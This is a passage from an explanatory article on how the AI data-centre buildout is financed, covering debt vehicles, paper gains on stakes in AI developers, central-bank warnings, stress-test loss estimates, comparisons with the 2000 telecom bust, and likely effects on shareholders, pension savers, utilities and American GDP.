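A vehicle set up for Anthropic in June 2026 shows how suppliers can end up with these risks. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged for it to borrow $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. This keeps the debt off Anthropic's books. If Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle sells the chips, and their manufacturer, Broadcom, has promised to make up a shortfall. Because of that promise, the safest part of the debt carries an interest rate close to Broadcom's own. But Anthropic is most likely to stop paying if demand for AI computing collapses,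 which would also hurt Broadcom's chip sales. Hepp compares this to the bond insurers before 2008, whose guarantees were weakest when investors needed them.

### Profits that exist only on paper

A company that owns part of an AI developer can report a profit when the developer's value rises, even if it sells none of its stake. That value is usually set by new funding rounds until the developer goes public, and by the share price after that.

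When Anthropic's shares rebounded after its flotation, a cloud company with a 10 per cent stake would have gained at least $67 billion on paper within two weeks. Accountants normally record such gains below operating profit, so they don't affect a cloud unit's profits, but they count towards net profit, which investors use to judge whether a share is expensive.

Suppose a company worth $2 trillion earns $80 billion from its business and records a $20 billion gain on its stake in an AI developer. Its shares trade at 20 times net profit, but 25 times what the business earned. If the developer's value falls, the company must report a loss on its stake, perhaps just as the developer is cutting its spending on cloud computing.

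### The central banks' warnings

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank is concerned that this financing ties more lenders and companies together, so trouble at one is more likely to spread to others. It also said that AI investment had supported global growth and that Britain's financial system had been resilient through the year's market swings.

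*Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reported the Bank's estimate that the hyperscalers' total potential exposure was just over $4 trillion. That figure includes SpaceX as well as the usual five companies. It is far larger than Hepp's because it counts leases, guarantees and agreements to buy equipment as well as existing debt. It gives an idea of how much the companies might have to pay for even if customers don't appear, but it isn't an estimate of losses, since a company that honours an agreement to buy chips receives the chips.

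Warnings from the BIS grew more serious during 2026. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) judged the risks to financial stability moderate but noted that share prices had run far ahead of what debt markets implied. The BIS's annual report in June said that a sudden reassessment of risk, triggered by higher interest rates or an AI bust, could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 financial crisis did. In October, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) found that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were financing a rising share of the buildout.

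Hepp disagrees with the comparison to 2008. In his stress test, a severe fall in AI shares leads to $60–140 billion of losses on AI loans, or about 6 to 13 per cent of the debt in the table. Private-credit funds and specialised infrastructure funds hold most of the riskiest loans, and banks are usually repaid before them. Many of the funds don't rely on short-term borrowing, so they can't suffer the kind of run that brought down banks in 2008. In undated slides titled *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, also doubted that AI financing would cause a financial crisis, "at least not yet".

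Hepp and the BIS disagree less than they appear to, because Hepp estimates defaults on AI loans, whereas the BIS describes what could happen if investors became more cautious about lending to everyone. A retail chain with no connection to AI could then find it harder to refinance its debts. Hepp's figures are also based on what companies have borrowed so far. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the buildout to cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). If AI debt doubled and the same proportion went bad, the losses would be $120–280 billion.

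### Is the borrowing safer than it was in 2000?

The global telecom industry owed more than $1 trillion by the time of its bust. Hepp's total for AI is about the same, but the American economy is now more than three times as large in dollar terms. The comparison is loose because the telecom figure includes old telephone companies as well as the new carriers.

A more important difference is that today's borrowers have other income. A carrier such as Winstar had little income except from a network that few people were using. The hyperscalers' outstanding bonds equal only about eight and a half months of their operating cash flow, most of which comes from advertising, shopping and software that people were already paying for. PIMCO's analysts pointed out that four of the five have barely more debt than cash, and that technology is still the least indebted sector in the United States. PIMCO has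 an interest in this view because it bought some of Hyperion's debt, but the figures support it.

One concern is that debt is moving to weaker borrowers. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that outside investors will provide more than half of the $2.9 trillion hyperscalers need for extra computing between 2025 and 2028. He also notes that AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, so they rent computing from hyperscalers, whose credit lenders trust. If a developer can't pay, the hyperscaler may still owe rent on the data center.

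CoreWeave's shares tumbled in October 2026 and the price of insurance against its default jumped, as Ma reported, while American interest rates were rising. Its chief executive replied that its signed contracts were more than enough to cover its debts, and Nvidia's chief executive said CoreWeave needed no financial rescue. Both men have an interest in reassuring lenders, though rising chip rents during 2026 gave their claims some support.

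AI has two kinds of borrower, and only the neoclouds and some project vehicles closely resemble the telecom carriers of 2000. The hyperscalers could probably survive a bust by cutting their capital expenditure, which would protect their bondholders but pass much of the damage on to suppliers and builders.

### Who would lose

**Shareholders** would lose the most. In Hepp's stress test, AI-related shares fall by $10–14 trillion, roughly a hundred times the losses on loans. He chose that range to study the effects of a severe fall, not as a forecast. As in earlier crashes, much of the loss would be paper gains. Someone who bought a share at $20 and held it as it rose to $100 and fell to $40 would still be $20 ahead, while someone who bought it at $100 would have lost $60.

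**Pension savers** are often indirect lenders to the AI buildout. Private-credit funds would take many of the first losses on loans, and their investors include pension plans, university endowments and insurers. A pension fund might own a hyperscaler's shares, part of a data-centre fund, a stake in a private-credit fund that lends to neoclouds, and bonds backed by data-centre rents. Its managers may count these as four different kinds of investment, but all four could lose value together if demand for AI computing is lower than expected. The losses could take years to appear because private loans seldom trade and funds revalue them only occasionally.

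**Suppliers** would lose sales first. In the same year, a chipmaker could also lose the value of its stakes in customers and have to pay out on its guarantees. The BIS warned that data-centre builders and hardware suppliers might struggle to raise money or repay their debts, according to 金融界's *BIS警告：AI投资热潮或酿系统性风险* (2026).

**Utilities and their customers** could lose money on power lines and substations, which cost about $400 million in Van Nieuwerburgh's example of a 200-megawatt campus. If a utility paid for them and planned to recover the money from the data centre over 20 years, but the data centre closed after five, about $300 million would be left to recover. If a regulator let the utility charge this to its other 500,000 customers, each would owe $600 before interest. If the regulator refused, the utility's shareholders would pay. Neither group would lose anything if the contract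 had required the developer to pay for the connection at the start.

Some people would gain from a bust. Furman argued that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without the AI boom (Fortune, 2025). Households paying electricity bills and people seeking a mortgage might therefore benefit if the spending stopped, provided they kept their jobs.

### The effect on American output

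AI spending has contributed less to American economic growth than it has often appeared to. Investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, but that calculation doesn't subtract imports. If an American company pays $100 for a server made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100, so GDP doesn't change. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that AI investment contributed much less to growth after allowing for imports.

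In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP. Assuming that three quarters of this extra spending went on imports, he estimated that the buildout by itself raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent.

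The rise in share prices had about as much effect as the buildout, because people who feel richer spend more. Seven AI-related companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Together, the buildout and the stock-market boom raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman left out any productivity gains from AI itself.

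The boom also displaced other spending. The economy was already near full employment, so extra demand raised interest rates, which discouraged house-building and other investment that relies on borrowing. Excluding data centres and power, construction of offices, factories and other commercial buildings fell by 13 per cent over the past year, after adjusting for costs. Furman doesn't attribute all of that fall to AI.

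If the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, the model implies roughly the reverse effect, with growth about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. An economy that would have grown by 2 per cent in the first year would grow by about 1.5 per cent, which is a slowdown but not a recession.

The Economist was gloomier in an article that The Nightly reprinted as *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand*. It calculated that a fall in share prices as large as the dot-com crash would cut American households' net worth by 8 per cent. By one rule of thumb, they would then reduce their spending by 1.6 per cent of GDP, enough to cause a recession. It expected the drop in spending to do far more harm than any loss of AI investment, whereas in Furman's simulation the two do about equal harm.

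The estimates differ partly because the rule of thumb covers only the initial cut in spending. Some of that cut would fall on imported goods, and the Federal Reserve would probably lower interest rates, as Furman assumes in his model. But inflation was above target in late 2026, so the Fed might be slower to lower them than it was in 2001.

Furman's estimate may be too mild for another reason. He describes the model as basically symmetric, with a bust doing about as much harm as an equal boom does good, but a bust can set off a chain of defaults and a boom has no equivalent effect. According to Fortune (2026), the BIS pointed out that earlier investment booms of this kind had ended in recessions and that American households now hold more of their wealth in shares than in past decades. Furman cautions that his result comes from a single model. If most of the losses stay with shareholders,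 a mild slowdown looks more likely than a deep recession, but whether they do depends on loans and guarantees that central banks say they can't see clearly.

### How this differs from the Beanie Baby losses

Beanie Baby collectors mostly paid with their own money. A late buyer who lost $240 on Stripes the tiger bore the whole loss, because there was no lender to repay. A collector who paid $5 each for 500 toys could lose at most $2,500. The crash cost many households money but did not harm banks or pension funds.

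An AI bust would also hurt millions of households, mostly through shares and pensions. By The Economist's figures, a household with a net worth of $500,000 would lose $40,000 if it lost the average proportion of its wealth. Wealthier households would lose more because they own more shares, and many others would lose little unless they lost their jobs in the bust. Pension savers may have no practical way to find out how much of their fund's money has gone into loans for data centres, whereas Beanie Baby collectors knew what they owned.
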